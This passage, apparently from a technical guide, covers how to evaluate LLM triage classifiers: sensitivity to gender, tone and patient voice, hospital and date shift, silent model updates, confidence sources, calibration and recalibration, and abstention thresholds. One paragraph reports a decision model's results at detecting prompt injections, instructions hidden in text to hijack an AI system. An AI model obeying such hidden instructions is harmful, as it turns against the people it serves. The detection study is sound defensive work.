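| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

(The paper's summary table prints −12.5 for DeepSeek's visit decisions. Its detailed results give −22.5, which is also the only figure that fits the average.)

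MedGemma looks the most stable, but its initial accuracy was only 74%. Always giving the most common answer would have achieved about 84%.

The control rules out the simplest objection, that the models changed their answers only where physicians also did. But some of the losses are smaller on the retained cases. GPT-4o loses about 5.4 points there under a colourful tone, roughly half the headline figure.

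The researchers selected the cases on which the physicians' majority was steady, so the physicians' +0.8 is not evidence that they are steadier than the models. The physicians' majority changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Different physicians read the different versions, so some of these changes must come from ordinary disagreement between physicians. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a second group of physicians to read the unchanged texts.

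A rewrite can also change the clinical picture without changing physicians' answers from "yes" to "no". For example, "some difficulty swallowing" is slightly less alarming than "difficulty swallowing", even if both deserve a visit. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, but in their appendix they call the remaining losses a "conservative lower bound" on sensitivity to surface features, which is a stronger claim than their design supports.

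The control also doesn't show that gender or tone caused the losses. On visit decisions, DeepSeek lost between 21 and 24 points under all four rewrites, although removing a patient's gender and adding "really" have little in common. GPT-4o produced every rewrite, so the losses may come from some other change it made to the text. The researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite the cases without changing gender or tone.

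### Why an earlier comparison is harder to interpret

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared 36 medical students with four older models, including GPT-4, on 800 texts. They concluded that the models were more affected than the students by changes of gender and style, but less affected by changes of format. When GPT-4 turned a case description into a simulated consultation and then summarised it, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations changed little overall. A clinic that gives its staff AI-written summaries should therefore test the staff's decisions as well as the classifier's.

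The conclusion about gender and style is weaker because it depends on mutual information, which measures how much the decision on one version of a case reveals about the decision on the other. Mutual information is low whenever someone gives almost every case the same answer, however consistent they are. A model that recommends self-management for 1% of patients, and always gives both versions of a case the same answer, scores about 0.08 bits. A student who recommends it for 40% of patients and changes 10% of the decisions between versions scores about 0.51 bits, and so looks much more stable despite being less consistent. The models in this study almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a test or referral, so their scores were likely to be low whether or not gender and style affected their recommendations.

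### When patients tell the story themselves

Many people's descriptions of an illness differ from a clinician's by more than a few intensifiers. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, a socioeconomic voice (a patient with money and work worries) and a cultural voice (a patient who draws on family, tradition and bodily metaphor). A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept all the original facts. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered multiple-choice questions about the cases. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% with the cultural voice. Larger models were more accurate, but the patient voices lowered their accuracy by at least as much.

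In the clinical version of one case, a patient with dementia has no hallucinations. In the cultural version, this becomes "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but given the cultural version, eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details, such as a home remedy, so voice is not the only difference. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor the amount of added detail explained the gap. In 84 cases the retelling also included the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. They also used a more random generation setting for the patients' versions, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from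 that of voice.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap. When the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical note and then answered from the note alone, the gap roughly halved and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. The rewriting step sometimes adds plausible details that the patient never gave, so a clinic that adopts it has to check the notes as well as the labels.

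### Evidence on newer models

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these studies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where physicians would have accepted either of two triage levels, playing down the symptoms raised the share of responses with a shifted level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 shifted responses, 30 stayed within the acceptable range.

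Race and sex had no significant effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with ChatGPT Health underestimating urgency from 8 points less often to 14 points more often for Black patients than for white patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not vary tone, so their results do not show whether newer models are more robust to the changes that worsened GPT-4o's performance most.

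Models that reason before answering may not be more robust. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, had the largest drop in performance in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that reasoning offered little benefit for emergency triage.

### When a changed label is correct

Swapping a patient's gender tests robustness only if the correct label does not depend on gender. *Sense and Sensitivity* did not swap gender in cases that contained words such as "pregnancy", "prostate" or "estrogen", but a word list cannot catch every case where gender matters. For example, a 25-year-old woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, but her message might not contain any of the listed words. If the label becomes more urgent when "man" changes to "woman" in such a message, the change is correct,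 but it counts as a failure in a simple flip rate.

Lee and colleagues gave seven models twelve versions of each patient, covering two sexes and six racial categories, and treated every difference in the triage decisions as bias. They acknowledge that sex can justify a different decision and describe equal treatment as an assumption, which they made because the emergency triage guidelines contain no rules based on demographics.

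Singh and colleagues found that each retelling without a numerical age widened the gap by about 2 points. A patient's age can help to identify the illness, so a perturbation that removes it can remove diagnostic information.

Evaluators can handle this by asking clinicians to label both versions of a case before the classifier processes either. The clinicians decide whether the label must stay the same, should change, or could reasonably go either way. Evaluators then count an error only when the classifier changes a label that must stay the same or keeps one that should change.

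Hiding sex from the classifier avoids some bias but removes information that it sometimes needs. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited five models for gender bias in emergency triage. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *LLMs show significant gender bias in medical triage, study finds*, flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to underestimate women's urgency. Hiding demographic details reduced the bias in Gemini, but some remained in DeepSeek.

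Evaluators should also check whether a gap between men and women comes from the stated gender or from the cases themselves. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma was less accurate on visit decisions for female patients than for male ones. When the patients' stated genders were swapped, it was still less accurate on the cases that had originally been about women, so the gap probably has more to do with the kinds of illness in those cases than with the stated gender.

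### New hospitals, languages and dates

A classifier can also become less accurate because it receives different patients. If x is the text of a case and y its correct label, a population has a distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The mix of cases that arrive, P(x), changes when a clinic opens in a district with older patients, and the correct label for a given text, P(y | x), changes when a hospital has a different triage protocol. Any change in the base rate also affects how far users can trust the classifier's probabilities.

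Lee and colleagues point out that triage protocols vary between hospitals and over time, and that staff often learn them on the job, so they are unlikely to be in an LLM's training data. GPT-4o assigned the right triage level to 79% of the tidy case studies in an official triage handbook, but to 57% of real records at a US hospital and 52% at a Korean one. The US hospital's reference labels were nurses' first assessments and contain mistakes, which may account for part of the drop.

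A random split of the data would hide this kind of problem, because cases from the same hospital and the same months would appear in both halves. Lee and colleagues instead took training cases from one Korean hospital and test cases from another, and they split the US data by date, training on 2014–2016 and testing on 2017–2019. When they gave GPT-4o the 40 most similar training cases alongside each new patient, its accuracy rose from 52% to 72% at the second Korean hospital and from 57% to 68% on the later US dates. Examples from one hospital can help at another. However, both Korean hospitals were urban academic centres, and a rural clinic would be a harder test.

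An evaluator with data from several hospitals can leave out each one in turn, keeping its cases out of the training data, the prompt's examples and the choice of thresholds. The evaluator then reports accuracy at every left-out hospital. Testing at the original hospital as well shows how much accuracy is lost by moving to a new one. The dates of test cases matter too. The US test cases were newer than the examples but older than GPT-4o, so they could test only whether the examples had gone out of date. To test whether the model is out of date, an evaluator needs cases from after its training data ends.

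*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that a commercial LLM's triage recommendations changed with the language of the prompt, even when the clinical content stayed the same. The study attributes this to the model inferring the patient's location, and therefore the available health care, from the language. Its controls included stating the location and back-translating prompts. The correct recommendation can reasonably depend on how far away the nearest hospital is, but a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid or Chicago, so a classifier that needs the location should be given it explicitly.

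### Updates that users do not notice

A classifier needs retesting whenever its model changes, even if the population stays the same. A company that hosts a model can update it without changing its name, and a clinic's test results then describe a system it no longer uses. To compare two named versions, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran GPT-5 through the same procedure as GPT-4o, with the same 500 emergency cases, 32 demographic labels, unlabelled control and four questions. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's demographic label at least as much as GPT-4o's, and it seemed worse on several measures.

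A clinic can do the same on a smaller scale by saving a set of cases with their perturbed versions, then running the set on a schedule and after every announced update. It should also run the set twice on the same day, because some labels change between identical runs. If 2% of labels differ between the same-day runs but 9% differ from last month's, the model or the software around it has probably changed. The clinic should not publish the cases, because they could end up in a later model's training data.

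### Why the average hides the worst group

Overall accuracy is an average over groups, weighted by their size:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of patients in group g) × (accuracy in group g)

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for fluent speakers of the local language and 70% accurate for everyone else. At a clinic where 90% of patients are fluent, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. At a clinic where half are fluent, it is 82.5%, even though accuracy within each group is the same. If the first clinic had reported accuracy for each group, the second could have predicted this drop from its own share of fluent patients.

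A model may perform worst on the group that its errors would harm most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three models on questions about respiratory illness. The table separates each model's 50 high-risk responses from its other 100.

| | Acceptable triage level, high-risk | Acceptable triage level, other | Too little urgency, high-risk | Too little urgency, other |
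| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 84% | 91% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 87% | 16% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 62% | 82% | 22% | 9% |

Grok's overall figure of 75% acceptable does not reveal that it got more than a third of the high-risk cases wrong.

Splitting patients by one attribute at a time can still miss a problem. Lee and colleagues found larger differences between the sexes in some racial groups than in others, so separate averages for sex and race could both look acceptable. However, finer groups contain fewer cases. With 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If an evaluator tests twelve groups of 50 and the true accuracy is 85% in all of them, the lowest result will typically be about 77% by chance. The evaluator should therefore choose the groups in advance, collect enough cases from the small ones, and check any bad result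 on new cases.

There is little evidence from actual use. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of such tools with real patients up to November 2025 and found four. All four tested rule-based tools, not LLMs. None compared triage accuracy between demographic groups, although three had collected details such as age and sex.

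People with a stake in the outcome may also change what they write to get a particular label, so evaluators have to test worst-case as well as average performance.

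## Where a classifier's confidence comes from and how to check it

Even a classifier whose labels never flip gets some cases wrong, and its confidence score should help identify them. How well the score does this depends partly on how the developer obtains it.

### Six sources of a confidence score

| Source | How to obtain the score | Extra cost | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Renormalize the probabilities of the option keys | None | Token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold |
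| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its label is to be right | A few tokens or a second call | Text only |
| Agreement | Run the case several times and take the share of runs that give the most common label | One call per run | Text only |
| Self-check | Ask the same model whether its label is correct | A second call | Usually token probabilities |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the label is right | Labelled cases for training | The model's weights |
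| Decision model | Read the probability it returns | None | The model's interface |

Token probabilities take little compute to obtain but can be extreme. Rafe and Das found that Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of at least 0.999 to its top option in 78% of workflow decisions, although only 74% of its answers were right.

When LLMs state a probability, they often use only a few distinct values. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities and got only eight different values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers.

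Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't reveal mistakes the model makes every time. In JudgeSense, Llama 3.1 8B never changed its coherence ratings on identical prompts, so this measure would have given every rating full confidence, whether or not it was correct.

Decision models can return two numbers that are easy to confuse. For a question with K options, Jev reports a probability for each option and also a "confidence", which Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give as

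confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

where p_max is the highest of the probabilities. If a triage question with three options returns 0.81 for "emergency", the confidence is (3 × 0.81 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.72. With a threshold of 0.80, the message would pass on one number and fail on the other.

### Calibration: does 0.80 mean 80%?

A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that score 0.80, about 80% of the labels are right. To check this, evaluators sort cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

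ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. The table shows 100 hypothetical messages in three bins.

| Messages | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 (45 right) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 (21 right) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 (14 right) | 0.10 | 0.020 |

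The ECE is 0.075. The classifier is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, but these errors don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because accuracy within each bin varies by chance. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, estimate this noise floor by simulation. They keep the classifier's scores, mark each label right with a probability equal to its score, and average the resulting ECE over 200 repetitions. With 500 cases, the floor ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 across questions, so an ECE of 0.04 could reflect serious miscalibration on one question and only chance on another.

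The Brier score avoids bins. If p_i is the confidence in label i, and y_i is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong,

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, and reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. If every message in the table has its bin's average confidence, the Brier score is 0.156. Replacing each confidence with the bin's actual accuracy would remove all the miscalibration but lower the score only to 0.150. Most of the score comes from wrong labels that the classifier cannot separate from right ones, so a poor Brier score does not by itself show poor calibration. Some studies, including Rafe and Das's, add up the squared errors over all the options, which doubles the score when there are two options, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

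### Ranking: do right labels score higher than wrong ones?

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means incorrect labels tend to score higher than correct ones.

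Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 messages correctly, and gives every right label a confidence of 0.65 and every wrong one 0.55. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.60 would catch every mistake. But it is poorly calibrated. With ten equal-width bins, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39, and a clinic that requires a score of 0.90 before acting would send every message to a nurse. (With two bins, both groups fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.17, so the result depends heavily on the choice of bins.) A classifier that also labels 80 messages correctly but gives all 100 a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so its score doesn't help the clinic choose which messages to check.

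Deußer and colleagues found a milder case of good ranking with poor calibration when they used Jev to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. Jev's probabilities ranked attacks above harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.982, but half of the attacks scored below 0.5, so Jev missed them at that threshold.

### What stated percentages measure

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Fifty questions tested spatial reasoning, fifty precise arithmetic and fifty the recall of single words from well-known texts. The other fifty were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right.

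Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The table includes a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
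| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is the Brier score, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro only before rounding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make a better comparison, because they are about equally accurate but Gemini's ECE is twice as high. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. The questions also differ from triage, where a model may be wrong because it misread a message and have no sign that it is guessing.

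Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence estimates correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". A score that reflects only correctness should predict this choice about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

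If a model answers whenever its confidence passes some threshold, confidence will be a very good predictor of whether it answers, even if that confidence reflects only correctness. To test whether this explains the gap, Kumaran took the stated confidence of the four models that did not reason before answering and removed the part that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the models answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether they were correct (0.49), which suggests that stated confidence reflects more than correctness. This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, but controlling for actual correctness and question difficulty led to the same conclusion.

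In those four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. On one exam benchmark, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 over 98% of the time. Token probabilities lost this advantage in models that reason before answering, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

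Access to a model's weights may not help much either. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered. The probes predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66, roughly what the ordinary scores achieved when combined. The result may depend on when the probe reads the activity. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that activity just before the answer contains information about confidence that neither token probabilities nor stated confidence fully convey.

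### Asking the model to check its label

In a self-check, the model sees its own label and has to reply "True" or "False". The developer then computes

self-check score = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this score with token probabilities in five small open models. The answer options were several tokens long, so Phalod combined each option's token probabilities in two ways, by averaging and by summing their logarithms. The table gives the AUROC for some of the results.

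| | Averaged | Added up | Self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science questions | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, common misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, common misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On science questions, the self-check replaced a nearly useless confidence score for Qwen2.5 7B with a good one. On questions about common misconceptions, it did worse than adding up the token probabilities, which needs no second model call. TinyLlama's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. A likely reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will also rate it as correct in the self-check, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

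The two ways of combining probabilities sometimes select different answers, so the comparison is slightly uneven. They give the same result in a classifier with one-token option keys. Phalod also found that a self-check can improve ranking while making calibration worse, so evaluators need to measure both. All five models are far weaker than current frontier models, which may be better at checking their own answers.

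### How good are decision models' probabilities?

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets in September 2026. On 22 datasets where Jev chose from a list, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the unweighted average across datasets was 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, and its calibration was worst where its accuracy was low. On a six-way emotion task, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.279.

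The yes-or-no probabilities were slightly too low on average when requests contained a single question. The average probability of "yes" was 0.465, and "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time. The probabilities were far too high when requests contained one question for each of many possible labels, most of them rare. The average was then 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. A clinic that asked about 28 symptoms in one request could therefore get far too many positives.

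Deußer and colleagues ran the same requests through Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and read its token probabilities. Its ECE averaged 0.075 over 33 datasets, compared with 0.074 for Jev, so Jev had no advantage on this measure despite being built for decisions. Jev's results on public datasets may also overstate its performance. It did better on the calculation-heavy subjects of a well-known exam benchmark than on the others, although its vendor lists arithmetic as a weakness. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev was exposed to the questions in training.

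Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new cases whose labels follow from a written rule. In one task, the model assigns a support ticket a priority from 0 to 4. It starts with 0, 1 or 2 for urgency, then adds a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% across wordings of this rule that all meant the same thing.

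Jev was underconfident on all six questions in the main calibration test, whereas Deußer and colleagues found overconfidence on most choice questions. Jev's confidence still separated its correct answers from its errors at least as well as any other decision model's did, but it failed on cases with missing information. When the testers deleted the account type, two priority levels fitted equally well, yet Jev put an average probability of 0.89 on one of them.

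Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions when a program acts on the probabilities. Sharma and colleagues assumed that missing a phishing email does as much harm as 20 false alarms. Under that assumption, a program should flag any email with a probability of phishing above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's top answer was right for about 98% of the emails, but Jev gave nearly all the legitimate ones a phishing probability above 4.8%. As a result, the program flagged 498 out of 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

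### Do the probabilities fit together?

If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to a message being an emergency, it should assign 0.3 to the message not being one. Probabilities that satisfy rules like this are coherent. An evaluator can check coherence without knowing any correct labels, but coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, because 0.7 and 0.3 can both be wrong.

Li and colleagues checked it on 160 texts with three possible labels each. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which of the three was correct. The table shows how far the probabilities of "is X" and "is not X" were from summing to 1.

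| | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 |

Random variation between runs accounts for only about 0.013 of Jev's error. Qwen gave "no" the higher token probability for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, so a program that used these probabilities could reject both "this is an emergency" and "this is not an emergency". Li and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, so some of these errors may reflect sensitivity to wording in general.

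Jev did less well with three labels. When it judged each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1. They also differed by about 0.09 from the probabilities it gave the same labels in a multiple-choice question. A developer who sets a threshold using one form of question should therefore not apply that threshold to the other.

### Why no model can be calibrated for everyone

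In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no vendor can promise every user calibrated probabilities. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Two organisations that send the same text with the same question receive the same probability, even if such texts turn out positive more often at one than at the other.

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set of 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 other messages. It gives a score of 0.70 to 70 of the emergencies and 30 of the others, so 70% of the messages with that score are emergencies. A clinic then receives 2,000 messages, of which 5%, or 100, are emergencies. If only the base rate differs, 7% of the emergencies and 3% of the other messages still score 0.70. That is 7 emergencies and 57 others, so only about 11% of the messages with that score (7 / 64) are emergencies. If the clinic assumed that a message scoring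 0.70 was probably an emergency, it would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

The same calculation works for any score. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33. Then

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate) / (odds of the old base rate)

Here the new odds are 2.33 × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.123, which is a probability of 0.123 / 1.123 ≈ 0.11.

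The argument is weaker when the text makes the answer clear. Sharma and colleagues varied the share of angry customers from 20% to 80%, and Jev's average probability of anger rose from 0.23 to 0.77 without any loss of accuracy. Angry messages contained clear signs of anger, so the base rate hardly mattered. The base rate matters most for ambiguous messages, which are also the ones where a clinic relies on the score. For example, "My chest feels tight" is more likely to be an emergency in a cardiac clinic than in a student health service.

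### Recalibrating on local labels

An organisation can correct the scores with its own labelled cases. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. If the model returns only probabilities, the organisation can raise each one to the power 1/T and divide each result by the sum of the results. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. Values of T above 1 reduce overconfidence and values below 1 reduce underconfidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues chose the T that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 labelled questions, then used it on 1,000 others.

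Temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate. With two labels, a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever the value of T, so 0.70 can never become 0.11. Platt scaling, which Molas recommends, adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

In the clinic example, a = 1 and b = ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94 turn 0.70 into 0.11. Molas suggests that a few hundred labelled cases can be enough to estimate a and b, but at a base rate of 5%, 300 messages contain only about 15 emergencies. A clinic could label extra emergencies, but it would then have to correct for the higher base rate in its sample.

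When Rafe and Das fitted temperatures on held-out labels, Jev's pooled expected calibration error (ECE) on four social-science tasks fell from 0.251 to 0.038. Pooling hides some of the remaining error, because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another. After scaling, the decision models they tested still had ECEs between 0.031 and 0.105 on individual tasks.

A correction fitted on one task can worsen calibration on another. Kev-9B, an open decision model, comes with a fixed temperature of 2.30, which raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.377 on a task with 150 options. Organisations therefore need to recalibrate separately for each question and list of options, and check the result on cases they did not use for fitting. They should repeat both steps when the model, the wording or the mix of patients changes.

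Even good recalibration largely preserves the ranking of cases by confidence. With two labels, temperature scaling does not change the order, and with more it can reorder only some cases. Rafe and Das found that Laya, another open decision model, achieved a low ECE after scaling mainly because its probabilities moved towards equal values for every option. These probabilities accurately reflected how little the model could distinguish between the options, but they were no more useful for identifying which of its labels were wrong.

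## Scoring abstention: error rate against share of cases decided

A classifier combined with a threshold on its confidence score is a selective classifier. If f(x) is the label for case x, g(x) its confidence score and τ the threshold, the system returns f(x) when g(x) ≥ τ and abstains when g(x) < τ. Two numbers describe how it performs at a given threshold:

coverage = (cases accepted) / (all cases)

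selective risk = (errors among accepted cases) / (cases accepted)

The table shows a hypothetical clinic's classifier at three thresholds, with 1,000 messages.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3% |
| Medium | 900 | 54 | 90% | 6% |
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 100% | 11% |

Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

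### When to accept a label

The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong label costs C, a review costs R, and reviewers are always right. If a label has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × C on average, and sending it to a reviewer costs R. Accepting is at least as good when (1 − p) × C ≤ R, which gives

p ≥ 1 − R/C

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If an error costs ten times as much as a review (C = 10, R = 1), the threshold is 0.9. If a review costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and abstaining is never worthwhile.

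The rule applies to each case, not to the average of the accepted cases. With these costs, the clinic in the table pays 21 × 10 + 300 × 1 = 510 at the high threshold and 54 × 10 + 100 × 1 = 640 at the medium one. The medium threshold costs more even though its selective risk of 6% is below the break-even error rate of 10%, because the 200 extra messages it accepts contain 33 errors, a rate of 16.5%. Accepting those messages saves the clinic 200 in reviews but adds 330 in errors.

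Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share e of the cases they receive, and their errors cost the same as the classifier's, a review costs R + C × e in total. The rule becomes

p ≥ 1 − R/C − e

If the reviewers' error rate e is 0.05, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85, and if e is 0.20, it drops to 0.70. A review is worthwhile only if the classifier's chance of being wrong exceeds the reviewer's by more than R/C. Here e is the reviewers' error rate on the cases the classifier refers to them. These are often ambiguous, so an error rate measured on ordinary cases will probably be too low.

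Some errors may also be more serious than others. Suppose the penalty is 20 for missing an emergency, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. By the same reasoning, the program should accept "emergency" when its probability is at least 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, and "not an emergency" when its probability is at least 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. With a single threshold for both answers, the program would either miss too many emergencies or send nurses many cases that it could have flagged as emergencies itself.

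Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, go further and give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost, L. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses C_R. The best policy is to answer when

p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

With L = 10 and C_R = 2, the threshold is 8/11, or about 0.73. This is Chow's rule again, because an error scores 1 + L points below a correct answer and a refusal scores 1 + C_R points below it. Lei and colleagues also prove that limiting the number of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to applying a fixed penalty to each. A clinic with too few nurses can therefore account for the shortage by raising the refusal penalty. Setting L is harder. The benchmark used LLMs to rank questions by how bad an error would be, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators.

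An organisation that can't quantify the harm of errors can set a target instead, such as the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 2%, or the lowest selective risk with a coverage of at least 80%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both targets lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, which accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to a cut-off. Meeting a target exactly may require accepting only some of the cases at the cut-off, chosen at random. This matters for LLMs that state only a few distinct confidence values, because any threshold then accepts or rejects large groups of cases together.

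### The risk-coverage curve

To see every possible threshold at once, an evaluator ranks the test cases from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time and records the selective risk after each. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

AURC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the k most confident cases) / k, for k = 1 to N

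Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing by the total number of cases instead. The result, which they call generalised risk, is the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. It equals coverage times selective risk. The area under that curve is the AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the k most confident cases) / N, for k = 1 to N

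Lower is better for both. The table compares two systems that each label ten cases and make two errors. System A's errors are its most and least confident labels (ranks 1 and 10). System B's errors are at ranks 5 and 6.

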